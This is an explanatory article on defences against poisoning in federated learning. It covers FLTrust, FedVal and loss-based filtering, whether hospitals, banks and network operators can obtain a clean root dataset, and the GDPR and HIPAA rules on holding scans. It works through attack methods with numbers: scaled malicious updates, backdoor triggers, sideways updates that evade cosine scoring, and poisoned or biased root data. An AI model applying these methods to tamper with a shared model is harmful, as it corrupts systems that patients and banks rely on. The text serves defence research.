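# Why servers in federated healthcare, finance and intrusion detection often lack a clean validation dataset, and what this means for defences against poisoning

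## Federated learning, poisoning and the server's missing view of the data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without gathering the data in one place. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changes to the model to a coordinating server, which combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because people's photos and typed messages are good training material, but much of it is too private to upload. Organisations with a similar problem have since adopted the method. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) mentions WeBank, a Chinese bank that uses it to predict credit risk, and MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project of more than ten pharmaceutical companies.

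Federated learning lets parties train a shared model without trusting one another with their data, but they still have to trust one another's contributions. A participant, or client, can send changes that damage the model, which is known as poisoning. In some of the strongest published defences, the server checks every contribution against a small set of examples it has reason to believe are clean. It is unclear whether a server working for hospitals, banks or network operators can obtain such a set.

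### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the current model, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters), written $w_t$. It picks the clients that will take part and sends them the list. Client $k$ starts from $w_t$ and makes several passes through its own $n_k$ examples, nudging each parameter in the direction that reduces the model's error. It ends up with a slightly different list, $w_{t+1}^k$. The difference between the two lists, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, is the client's model update, and the client sends this to the server. The server then takes an average in which clients with more data count for more:

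$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples that the participating clients hold. The rule is called Federated Averaging (FedAvg). McMahan and colleagues wrote it as an average of the clients' models, which is equivalent.

Suppose three hospitals train a model together and hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 scans. For one parameter, they send updates of +0.2, +0.1 and −0.5. The server computes 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) and moves the parameter by +0.10.

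The formula does not limit what a client may send. If the smallest hospital is malicious and wants the parameter to move by −0.5 instead, it solves the same equation for its own term and sends −6.5. It has to guess what the other two will send, but honest updates shrink as training converges, so a rough guess can be close enough. Cao and colleagues therefore say that a single malicious client can manipulate a FedAvg model arbitrarily. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 federated-learning platforms from companies and universities. All 14 nevertheless provide FedAvg, and 11 have no stated protection against poisoning.

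### Ten hospitals or a million phones

How much a bad client matters depends on how many others there are. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or small connected gadgets, and there can be up to ten billion of them. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations such as hospitals and banks, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) puts their usual number between two and a hundred. Intrusion detection, where software classifies network traffic as benign or as an attack, can belong to either setting, since the clients may be a dozen companies or several thousand home routers.

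If ten hospitals with equally large datasets take part in every round, a bad one supplies a tenth of every average. If the server instead draws a thousand phones at random each round from a million with equal amounts of data, a given phone is drawn once on average in a thousand rounds, and it then supplies a thousandth of that round's average. The random draw alone gives a good deal of protection. In an example from Chen and colleagues, where the server draws ten of 100 clients per round, an attacker must control 71 clients to have a 99% chance that at least four of them are drawn.

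*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that much of the poisoning literature assumes too many malicious clients. Attack papers often assume that a quarter of clients are malicious, which for Google's Gboard keyboard would mean 250 million Android devices. With more plausible numbers, the attacks did less damage. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, the best data-poisoning attack with one bad client in a thousand lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4% under plain averaging. Direct tampering with the updates did more damage, lowering accuracy to 73.4% with only one bad client in ten thousand. But when the server used robust aggregation (any rule for combining updates that limits the influence of malicious clients), even one bad client in a hundred lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point in most settings. A simple cap on the size of each update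 worked about as well as the more elaborate rules.

Their argument for banks and hospitals is different. Corrupted training data had no effect in their cross-silo experiments, even on plain averaging. They consider tampering with updates unlikely there, because contracts bind the clients and professionals maintain the software. Practitioners seem to agree. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who work on such projects, many of them in healthcare and finance, and all of them described partnerships under legal contract. But Kuo and colleagues add that the contracts allow members to retaliate after an attack and do not defend against one. Nor does a hospital's contract bind an intruder who has broken into its systems. Contracts therefore affect how often attacks happen more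 than how much harm an attack would do. In a federation of ten, a single compromised member is already 10% of the clients, a thousand times the share that caused the ten-point drop with phones.

### Kinds of poisoning

Poisoning attacks differ in method and aim. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training data, and the client's ordinary software computes the update from it. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself. An attacker can use either method to raise the model's error in general, which is called an untargeted attack, or to plant a backdoor, which makes the model give an output the attacker chose whenever an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The examples below are invented.

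| | Hospital | Bank | Network monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone relabels scans that show tumours as clear | An insider marks confirmed frauds as legitimate payments | An attacker sends hostile traffic, slowly, while the monitor is recording what "normal" looks like |
| Model poisoning | Tampered software multiplies the hospital's update by ten before sending it | An insider swaps the computed update for one that lowers fraud scores | Malware on a gateway rewrites the update just before upload |
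| Untargeted attack | The shared model misreads scans of every kind | Credit-risk predictions become little better than guesses | False alarms pour in until the operators switch the monitor off |
| Backdoor | A small mark in the corner of any scan yields "healthy" | Payments with a certain reference code always pass | Packets of one unusual length always count as benign |

Data poisoning works by changing the update a client sends, so an attacker who controls the update directly can achieve anything data poisoning can. Avent and colleagues suspect the reverse is not true but know of no proof. But data poisoning can require much less access. In the network example, the attacker sends malicious traffic over the monitored network and never has to break into the monitor.

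Backdoors are harder to detect because the model still performs normally on inputs without the trigger. Avent and colleagues report that a single malicious update can be enough to plant one. They also cite an experiment in which attackers with 10% of the devices, equivalent to one hospital in a federation of ten, planted a backdoor even though the server was running anomaly detectors.

### What the server cannot see

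In the earlier example, three hospitals sent updates of +0.2, +0.1 and −0.5. The third may be a children's hospital, whose patients look different on a scan, or someone there may have swapped the labels. The server receives only the three numbers (in a real model, three lists of several million numbers), and either explanation can produce the same update.

Honest differences of this kind are called heterogeneity, or non-IID data. McMahan and colleagues define this using $F_k$, the model's average error on client $k$'s data, and $f$, its average error on all clients' data together. If the examples were distributed among the clients at random, $F_k$ would on average equal $f$. In the non-IID case, $F_k$ may be an arbitrarily bad approximation to $f$, so nothing in the set-up limits how far an honest client's update can point away from the rest. The causes can be mundane. An oncology specialist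 told Kuo and colleagues that CT scans vary between hospitals in details such as the number of scans and how long technicians wait between injections of contrast dye. A server would not learn about these differences from the parameters.

Differences between clients' data both help poisoners hide and weaken robust aggregation, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers. The −6.5 from earlier would stand out, but an attacker who has seen what honest updates look like can match their typical size and spread, and may settle for −0.5 in every round. A server that only compares updates with one another needs a limit on how far they can deviate. A strict limit excludes the children's hospital, which may be the only client with data the others lack, while a lenient one lets the attacker's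 small changes through. Cao and colleagues attribute this weakness to the lack of a "root of trust": the server has no client it can assume is honest, so every client might be malicious.

McMahan and colleagues note that, for certain simple language models, an update can reveal exactly which words a user typed. But a server that could reconstruct a scan from an update still could not tell whether the scan's label was correct. The server may also lack much coarser information. One researcher told Kuo and colleagues about a fraud-detection prototype whose partner company would not disclose its fraud rate, so the team took industry figures from interviews. Where clients use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, the server cannot examine individual updates either.

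### The root dataset

Cao and colleagues proposed that the server hold a small dataset that it trusts to be free of poisoning, and use it during training to judge the clients' updates. They call this a root dataset. Their defence, FLTrust, computes an update from the root dataset and scores each client's update by how closely its direction matches that of the server's update. Many papers call the same thing a clean validation dataset, a name that can cause confusion with several other kinds of data.

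A client usually holds back part of its own data to monitor its training. The server cannot rely on this local validation split, because a malicious client can choose what goes in it or report a false score.

A final test set measures the finished model. Avent and colleagues describe two ways of doing this. Engineers can run the model on a standard dataset in their own data centre, or they can send it to clients that took no part in training, which test it on their own data and report back. In the second case the server holds no data, so a federation can test its model without having a root dataset. A test set is also used only at the end, when a poor score can reveal damage but not who caused it, and it will miss a backdoor unless it happens to contain the trigger. The root dataset, by contrast, is used in every round and influences the model, which also makes it a bad choice for the final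 test.

A public benchmark dataset could serve as a root dataset if it closely resembled the clients' data, but such datasets are hard to find. McMahan and colleagues point out that people write text messages differently from Wikipedia articles, and that the photos on a phone differ from those on Flickr. Some of the practitioners whom Kuo and colleagues interviewed had built prototypes entirely on public data because the data owners would not cooperate. Data restrictions forced some developers to test on a different domain from the one they were building for.

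### Four premises

The claim that hospitals, banks and network operators need a different kind of defence consists of four premises, and the last follows only if the other three are true.

1. Strong defences against poisoning need a root dataset. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, present an attack that got past eight leading defences, and they grant that a trusted root dataset can help a server to limit model poisoning. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, reviewing work on the digit-recognition benchmark MNIST, describe simple aggregation rules as very vulnerable to backdoors unless the defence has clean validation data at the server. The results of Shejwalkar and colleagues pull the other way, but they concern untargeted attacks, and the reassuring ones for model poisoning come from large populations of devices.

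2. The root dataset has to meet demanding conditions. Size seems not to be the obstacle, since Cao and colleagues got good results with fewer than 100 examples. The examples do have to resemble the clients' combined data: in the same experiments FLTrust worked well as long as the two did not diverge too much. A server that never sees the clients' data has no direct way to check that.

3. Servers in these sectors cannot meet the conditions. Nguyen and colleagues, writing about federated learning on graph data, call it unrealistic that so many defences assume a clean validation set. Mouri and colleagues go further and say that a root dataset violates the basic design of federated learning, in which the server stores no client data. That seems too quick. The principle covers the clients' data, and Cao and colleagues have the service provider collect examples of its own. Whether a provider can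 do so for tumour scans, card fraud or network attacks depends on the law, on competition between the clients and on who is able to label the examples, and the answer need not be the same for all three.

4. Defences in these sectors must therefore rest on something else. Candidates exist. *GShield* (2025), for instance, presents a defence that claims to need no clean auxiliary data and no assumptions about how the clients' data vary. The server learns a baseline of normal update patterns and isolates the updates that depart from it. But the baseline has to come from somewhere, and if it comes from the clients, the defence is trusting that enough of them were honest while the server was learning it.

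## How a defence uses a clean dataset, and how good that dataset must be

With a root dataset, a server can test each update without looking at the other clients' updates. The simplest test is to apply the update to the model and count the changed model's mistakes on the root examples. FLTrust compares the directions of updates instead.

### Counting mistakes

Suppose the server for the three hospitals holds 100 labelled scans, and the current model misreads 20 of them. It misreads 18 with the first hospital's update, 19 with the second's and 45 with the third's, so the server leaves the third out of the average. This stops an attack if someone at the third hospital swapped the labels, but if the third is a children's hospital and all 100 scans show adults, the server may have excluded the federation's only data on children.

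Minghong Fang and colleagues proposed a rule of this kind in 2020. The server uses its own dataset to compute the loss of each client's model, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, and discards a fixed number of clients with the highest loss. Zeno, which Xie, Koyejo and Gupta published in 2019, also ranks updates by how they change the loss on a small sample. Cao and colleagues, three of whom had helped to devise Fang's rule, say that it is ineffective in many cases, but Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, count it among the stronger defences.

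Their main objection is that the server has to know how many clients to discard. If it discards too few, attackers get through, and if it discards too many, it loses honest clients, probably the unusual ones. Selecting clients at random makes this harder because the number of attackers varies between rounds. In one of their set-ups, the server draws ten of 40 clients per round. If 16 of the 40 are malicious, the average round has four attackers, but about a third of rounds have five or more, and a server that always discards four will then let at least one in. With ten hospitals that all take part in every round, the number would not vary in this way, but the server would still have to guess it.

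The FedVal server avoids the guess by weighting clients instead of discarding a fixed number. It computes the loss separately for each label $k$. Writing $L_{k,d}$ for client $d$'s loss on that label and $\bar L_k$ for the average over all clients, the client's score is, up to a constant factor,

$$S_d = \sum_k \left( b_k\,\frac{\bar L_k - L_{k,d}}{\mathrm{MAD}_k} + C \right)$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_k$ measures how widely the losses spread, and $C$, which Valadi and colleagues set to 3, gives an average client a baseline score. The factor $b_k$ is usually 1 but rises for labels on which the clients' models do badly, so that a client whose model has learned something about such a label counts for more. With $b_k = 1$, a client with average loss gets 3 points per label, a client whose loss is one $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ lower gets 4, and a client whose loss is three $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ higher gets 0. The server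 adds a similar term for the loss on all labels together, then averages the updates, weighted by their scores.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one root example per class was enough to withstand an untargeted attack, but stopping an attack that taught the model to label horses as deer took 75 examples in all. Valadi and colleagues conclude that ten examples per class give considerable protection. In their tests, the model still learned when 80% of clients were malicious, while Fang's rule failed at 40%.

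The horse attack has no trigger, although it is called a backdoor. The attackers relabelled their pictures of horses, so ordinary pictures of horses in the root dataset reveal the damage. A backdoor with a trigger might not raise the loss on clean pictures, in which case a server that checks that loss would miss it.

### FLTrust, step by step

An update is a vector with a direction and a length, and an attacker can falsify either. Each round of FLTrust goes as follows.

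1. The server sends out the current model and the clients train on their own data as usual. Meanwhile the server trains the same model on the root dataset, which gives it an update of its own, $g_0$.
2. For each client's update $g_i$, the server computes the cosine of the angle between $g_i$ and $g_0$. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The client's trust score is this cosine, with negative values replaced by zero (an operation called ReLU): $TS_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\cos(g_i, g_0))$.
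3. The server stretches or shrinks each client's update to the length of $g_0$: $\bar g_i = \frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\, g_i$.
4. The server averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score, and moves the model by a multiple of the result:

$$g = \frac{\sum_i TS_i\,\bar g_i}{\sum_i TS_i}$$

Unlike FedAvg, the defence does not weight clients' updates by dataset size, so a client cannot gain influence by claiming to hold a lot of data.

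Take a model with only two parameters and suppose the server's own update is $g_0 = (2, 0)$, which has length 2.

| | Update sent | Cosine with $g_0$ | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | (3, 4) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Client B | (4, 0) | 1 | 1 | (2, 0) |
| Attacker | (−30, 0) | −1 | 0 | (−2, 0) |

FLTrust gives (0.6 × (1.2, 1.6) + 1 × (2, 0)) / 1.6 = (1.7, 0.6). A plain average of the three updates gives about (−7.7, 1.3), which moves the first parameter a long way in the wrong direction.

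Cao and colleagues removed parts of the procedure to test what each contributes. They used MNIST-0.5, a version of the MNIST digits in which about half the examples of each digit go to one group of clients, so that the clients' data differ. There were 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 100 root examples. The table gives the share of test digits that the finished model got wrong. They designed the adaptive attack specifically against FLTrust. In the scaling attack, malicious clients plant a backdoor and multiply their updates by the number of clients.

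| Version | No attack | Adaptive attack | Scaling attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Negative cosines kept | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| No rescaling | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Server's update included in the average | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| Training on the root dataset alone | 0.21 | – | – |

The last row shows why the server needs clients. A model trained only on the 100 root examples gets 21% of digits wrong. Those examples are still enough for the server to judge which clients to trust, and with the clients' help the error falls to 5%. The row above it shows that the server should use its own update, $g_0$, only to judge the others. Cao and colleagues attribute the bad result in that row to the small size of the root dataset, which makes $g_0$ a poor update to learn from directly.

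### Holding out against a majority

Defences that only compare the clients' updates with one another, such as Krum, trimmed mean and the median, can fail when most clients are malicious, because the honest updates are then the outliers. FLTrust scores each client using only that client's update and $g_0$, so adding attackers does not lower an honest client's score, although it does reduce that client's share of the average.

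An attacker's update also scores zero unless it is within 90 degrees of $g_0$. Every update that enters the average therefore points at least slightly in the direction of $g_0$, and so does the average itself. In symbols, $g \cdot g_0 = \|g_0\|^2\, \frac{\sum_i TS_i^2}{\sum_i TS_i}$, which is positive whenever any client has a positive score. An attacker therefore cannot make the average point opposite to the update computed on the root dataset, however many clients it controls.

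The attacker can still push the update sideways. If the attacker in the example sends (3, −4) instead of (−30, 0), it gets a trust score of 0.6, the same as client A, and the result is about (1.6, 0). The second parameter no longer changes, because only client A was contributing to it and the attacker has cancelled that contribution.

The adaptive attack searches for the most damaging updates of this sort. Cao and colleagues gave the attacker $g_0$ and every honest update. On six datasets, with 20% of clients malicious, FLTrust's error under this and the other untargeted attacks was at most 0.04 higher than FedAvg's error without an attack. The error stayed close to that level when 40% to 60% of clients, depending on the dataset, ran the adaptive attack. The scaling attack's backdoor worked on at most 3% of triggered inputs, even though the root dataset contained no triggers.

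Cao and colleagues said that stronger attacks might exist, and later work supports this. Valadi and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Kasyap and Tripathy got past cosine-based defences by concentrating on a few important parameters. Cosine similarity detects such changes poorly. If $g_0$ has 10,000 entries, all equal to 1, and an attacker sends the same list with 100 signs reversed, the cosine is still 0.98. If those 100 parameters matter a great deal to the model, the attacker does serious damage and still gets an almost perfect trust score. A server that checks the loss might notice, because the loss measures how well the changed model performs.

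Cao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the distance between the model FLTrust learns and the best possible model, which holds for any number of malicious clients. One part of the limit shrinks with every round of training. The other part remains no matter how long training lasts, but it roughly halves when the root dataset has four times as many examples. This second part also grows with the number of parameters, so a hundred examples give a weaker guarantee for a large network than for a small one.

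The proof requires the loss to have a single lowest point and to curve upwards from it in every direction, which is not true of the neural networks in most of the experiments. It also requires the root dataset and every client's dataset to be independent samples from one distribution. A federation that includes a children's hospital breaks that assumption, whatever data the server holds. The number of honest clients does not appear in the formula, so the guarantee limits the harm attackers can do but does not establish that honest clients help. The evidence that they help is the drop in error from 21% to 5%.

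### What happens when the reference is wrong

Now suppose something is wrong with the root dataset, and the server computes $g_0 = (-1.6, 1.2)$. This has the same length as the old $g_0$ but points about 143 degrees away from it. Clients A and B and the attacker send the same updates as before. Client A's update is now at a right angle to $g_0$, so it scores 0. Client B's cosine is −0.8, so it also scores 0. The attacker's cosine is +0.8. It is the only client with a positive score, so it controls the whole result, which is (−2, 0). Rescaling has cut the length of the attacker's update from 30 to 2, but the attacker can still move the model by 2 units in every round.

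A smaller error in the reference can also give the attacker more than half the weight. If $g_0$ turns by 120 degrees, client A scores about 0.39, client B scores 0 and the attacker scores 0.5. A bad root dataset can therefore lead the server to remove honest clients that the attacker would have to compete with if there were no root dataset.

A root dataset has to be free of tampering, correctly labelled, and representative of the clients' data, even as those data change. It also has to come from a source the clients do not control. The experiments provide much more evidence about representativeness than about the other requirements.

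FLTrust uses 100 root examples by default, and when Cao and colleagues tried between 50 and 500 on MNIST-0.5, using more than 100 improved the results only slightly. But 100 examples is not a small amount of data in every setting. In their experiments on CH-MNIST, a dataset of tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer, each of the 40 simulated clients held 100 training images on average, as many as the server.

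#### Clean and correctly labelled

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may not withstand a poisoned root dataset. They say the poison could come from examples collected from the Internet or from an attacker inside the organisation, but they did not test either case. With a root dataset of 100 examples, an insider would probably not have to change many.

Honest labelling mistakes can have a similar effect, depending on whether they follow a pattern. In two-class logistic regression at the start of training, with every parameter at zero, swapping an example's label exactly reverses its contribution to the update. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, the wrong examples cancel some of the right ones, so on average $g_0$ keeps its direction but shrinks to 60% of its length. FLTrust rescales every client's update to that length, so training slows down. Mistakes with a pattern are worse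 because they change the direction of $g_0$. If whoever labelled the scans always missed one type of tumour, $g_0$ turns away from the updates of clients who labelled that tumour correctly, and FLTrust gives those clients lower trust scores.

#### Representative

To test how closely the root dataset has to match the clients' data, Cao and colleagues gave it too many examples of one class. They call that class's share of the dataset the bias. With ten classes, a bias of 0.1 means no distortion, and 0.4 means that 40 of the 100 examples belong to one class. Each cell below gives the error with no attack, then the error under the adaptive attack. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and HAR contains phone-sensor readings of activities such as walking and sitting.

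| Dataset | No distortion | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-0.5 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.16 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.18 / 0.27 | 0.21 / 0.68 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| HAR | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.07 / 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.48 |
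| CH-MNIST | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.13 / 0.89 | 0.13 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.89 |

FLTrust tolerates considerable bias in its clean dataset, then fails abruptly. On MNIST-0.5, the error at a bias of 0.4 was at most 0.08 under any of the attacks, but at 0.8 the adaptive attack raised it to 0.90, the same as random guessing among ten digits. On the tissue images, FLTrust failed at a lower bias, with the error under the adaptive attack rising from 0.14 at a bias of 0.4 to 0.89 at 0.6.

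The gap between the two figures in a cell may matter more in practice. At a bias of 0.6, the model trained on tissue images has an error of 0.13 if nobody attacks, barely worse than with a perfect root dataset. Operators who tested the finished model would therefore have no reason to suspect a problem with the root dataset until someone exploited it.

The experiment covers only one kind of mismatch, the wrong mix of classes. Cao and colleagues took the server's root examples from the same pool of tissue images as the clients' data. In practice, the more likely problem is that the server's images look different from the clients' images.

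Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private and Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning*, tried an extreme version of that. Their clients add random noise to their updates to protect individual records. The server computes an update from a few examples of its own and keeps the clients whose updates agree with it best. It drops the rest entirely, because the researchers found that graded weights like FLTrust's produce useless models when the noise is present. Two examples per class were enough when the server's data were of the same kind as the clients'. With 60% of clients flipping labels, the model reached 0.96 accuracy on MNIST and 0.74 on the same colorectal tissue images that Cao and colleagues used.

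They then gave the server examples from KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy did not exceed 0.20 on any of their four datasets, even with fewer attackers than before. Under label flipping it stayed below 0.10, worse than guessing. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the server's data must come from the same data space as the clients', but add that KMNIST may look too different from the clients' data and that a more similar dataset might work.

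That caveat is a large one, because the labels did not match either. A dataset that files a Japanese character under "3" contains no information about what a 3 looks like, so the defence's failure is unsurprising. A federation of hospitals would more likely face something in between, such as scans of the right diseases with the right labels, but from another scanner or another group of patients. Neither experiment covers that case, so it is unknown how much of this kind of difference a defence can tolerate.

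What counts as representative also depends on the defence. For FLTrust, the root dataset should have the same mix of classes as the clients' combined data. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a random sample of 100 payments will contain no fraud nine times out of ten. Valadi and colleagues instead use a balanced dataset, with equal numbers of examples from rare and common classes, because they want a model that does well on every class. Ten frauds and ten legitimate payments are easier to collect than a representative sample large enough to contain ten frauds, but ten frauds cannot cover every type of fraud.

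#### Current and independent

A root dataset may stop matching the clients' data over time. FLTrust computes a new $g_0$ in every round, but always from the same examples. If a hospital replaces its scanner or fraudsters change their methods, the affected clients' updates may start to point away from $g_0$. Their trust scores would then fall just when their data contain something new for the model to learn. This follows from the formula, but these experiments did not measure it, as they all use fixed datasets. The bias results suggest that some drift would be harmless, but that a federation would have little warning before further drift caused harm.

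Asking the clients for examples would be the easiest way to keep a root dataset current and representative, but a malicious client could then influence $g_0$, and the server would again be trusting the parties it wanted to check. The published experiments avoid this problem in a way that a real server cannot. Cao and colleagues took the root examples from the clients' clean data before any client had become malicious, then removed them from the clients' training sets to imitate independent collection.

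The dataset's independence also affects whether it stays secret. Xiang and colleagues assume that attackers do not know the server's examples. They did not test an attack tailored to that part of their defence because, they argue, an attacker could learn the examples only by taking full control of the server. But an attacker could learn them without that control if a client supplied them or if they come from a public dataset. FLTrust looks safer in this respect, since it withstood an adaptive attacker that knew $g_0$.

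### Data made by staff

Cao and colleagues suggest that the service provider's employees create and label the root dataset, which is affordable for 100 examples. They point out that Google had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to create a root dataset for next-word prediction. For digit recognition, a provider could hire people to label some digits.

Next-word prediction and handwritten digit recognition both suit the method unusually well. Employees who type messages are doing what the keyboard's users do, and nobody has to label the data, because the label is the next word typed. Almost anyone can read a handwritten digit and so label it. The employees' data is still an imperfect match for the users' data, since a technology company's employees may not write like the public, but the bias experiment suggests FLTrust can handle moderate differences.

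A radiologist can label existing scans, but a scan of a tumour has to come from a patient who has one, and the server must be allowed to hold the scan. Bank employees can make test payments and imitate frauds the bank has seen before, and a security team can run known attack tools on its own network, but neither can produce a new kind of fraud or intrusion on demand.

Server operators in these fields can easily produce the ordinary cases, such as scans of healthy volunteers, legitimate payments and everyday network traffic. A root dataset made only of those has a bias of 1.0. In the table, FLTrust failed at that level even without an attacker, with an error of 0.80 on MNIST-0.5 and 0.89 on the tissue images. The comparison is loose, because the single class in those tests was one of eight or ten, whereas ordinary cases make up the great majority of the data in these fields. But a server that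 trains only on legitimate payments will compute a $g_0$ that pushes the model towards classifying every payment as legitimate. The clients whose updates would help the model recognise fraud would then get the lowest trust scores.

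## Healthcare: what law, consent and hospital governance allow a server to hold

Hospital archives already hold the tumour scans that a server's staff cannot make themselves, and FLTrust would need only about a hundred of them. Papers on federated learning often cite two privacy laws to explain why the server has none: HIPAA, which governs health records in the United States, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data in the European Union. For example, *Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI using multisignal gradient fingerprinting* (Karami, Kebriaei and colleagues, 2026) states that the two laws "prohibit direct sharing of medical data".

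Karami and colleagues' own experiments suggest otherwise, since they used 436 scanning sessions from 376 people in OASIS, a public collection of brain scans. Researchers often lawfully share scans in this way. Other papers word the claim more carefully. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (Gorkhali and Shrestha, 2026) says that healthcare organisations "often cannot freely centralize patient data", and *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* (Alruwaili and Moulahi, 2026) calls central collection "difficult". Both wordings fit the law better, because the law mostly sets conditions and hospitals decide whether to meet them.

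### The GDPR

The idea of a ban has some basis in the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. Article 9 prohibits the processing of health data, with ten exceptions. The two most relevant to a root dataset are the patient's explicit consent and scientific research that rests on EU or national law with suitable safeguards. "Processing" covers almost anything done with data, including storage, so a server operator needs an exception to hold scans. A hospital also needs one to train a model on scans it already has, including in federated learning.

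The research exception depends partly on national law, and member states may add their own conditions for health and genetic data, so a federation with hospitals in five countries may have to satisfy five sets of rules. If the server is outside the EU, the rules on international transfers also apply.

The principle of purpose limitation also affects what a server can hold. An organisation that collected data for one purpose may not reuse them for an incompatible one. Hospitals make scans to treat patients, but the GDPR treats later scientific research as compatible if the researchers apply proper safeguards. A university consortium developing a model qualifies as scientific research more easily than a company that screens updates year after year for a product it sells.

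Data minimisation limits an organisation to the data it needs for its purpose. A root dataset of a hundred scans is much easier to justify under this rule than a copy of an archive. But the GDPR also requires researchers to use data that identify nobody whenever such data would serve the purpose, so the operator would have to explain why public or artificial images would not be enough.

### HIPAA

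HIPAA's Privacy Rule binds hospitals, insurers and the contractors who handle records for them. It gives a hospital several ways to release records for research.

| Route | Condition | What the server would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Each patient signs a permission for the use in question | Whatever the permission describes |
| Waiver | An ethics or privacy board finds that the risk to privacy is minimal and that the research is impracticable without the waiver and the data | The records the board approves |
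| Limited data set | The hospital removes names, record numbers and other direct identifiers, and the recipient signs a data-use agreement | Records that can still include dates, towns and postcodes |
| De-identification | The hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, or an expert finds the risk of identification very small | Records to which the Privacy Rule no longer applies |

Only the authorisation route needs the patient's signature. The limited data set probably suits a root dataset best because it keeps the dates, so an operator could tell if all its scans came from before the hospitals changed scanners. Removing the 18 identifiers instead leaves only the year of each date and puts everyone aged 90 or over in a single group.

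Both lists of identifiers include full-face photographs "and comparable images". This matters for head scans because software can reconstruct a face from them. Researchers often cut the face out of a scan before sharing it, which makes the shared scans look slightly different from the ones the hospitals train on.

### Coded scans and the definition of personal data

European hospitals commonly replace patients' names with codes before they share records, and keep the key that links codes to names. If the server's operator never receives the key, it is unclear whether the records are still personal data for that operator.

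The EU's Court of Justice ruled on coded data in *EDPS v SRB*, a non-medical case, on 4 September 2025. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* recounts that an EU agency had sent shareholders' comments, under codes, to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that coded data might not be personal data for a recipient without reasonable means of identifying anyone. The same data can remain personal for the sender, so a hospital would still need a legal ground for sending the scans.

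In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published draft guidelines that build on the ruling but weaken its value for a federation. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that when one organisation handles data on behalf of another, whether the data count as personal depends on the other organisation's perspective. A server that acts on the hospitals' instructions would therefore hold personal data even without the key, whereas a university that runs the server on its own behalf might not.

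Data-use agreements usually forbid the recipient to identify patients. According to Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026), the likelihood of identification must be insignificant for data to count as anonymous, and a contractual ban carries less weight than a legal one. A federation that relied on its members' promises would therefore have a weak case that its data is anonymous.

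The GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the regulation's definition of personal data. Under the proposed wording, reproduced in the National Law Review, information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed a different position on 21 October 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council would keep the present definition and add an Article 25a on when coded data are personal. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports a warning from the campaign group noyb that many coded identifiers would still fall outside the GDPR.

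Two other parts of the Council's text could matter more to hospitals. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists a common definition of scientific research, with some exemptions for researchers, and an exception that would allow the use of sensitive data to develop and operate AI systems, with added safeguards. This exception could cover a root dataset even if the scans remained personal data. None of this is law yet. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported on 24 November 2026 that the Council was still waiting for the European Parliament to adopt a position before talks could begin.

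### The European Health Data Space

Another EU law may do more than a new definition would to help servers obtain root datasets. The European Health Data Space Regulation entered into force in March 2025. From March 2029, when most of its provisions on research take effect, hospitals will have to make most kinds of health record available for approved purposes, including training and testing algorithms, unless patients opt out. The same will apply to genomic data and some other categories from March 2031.

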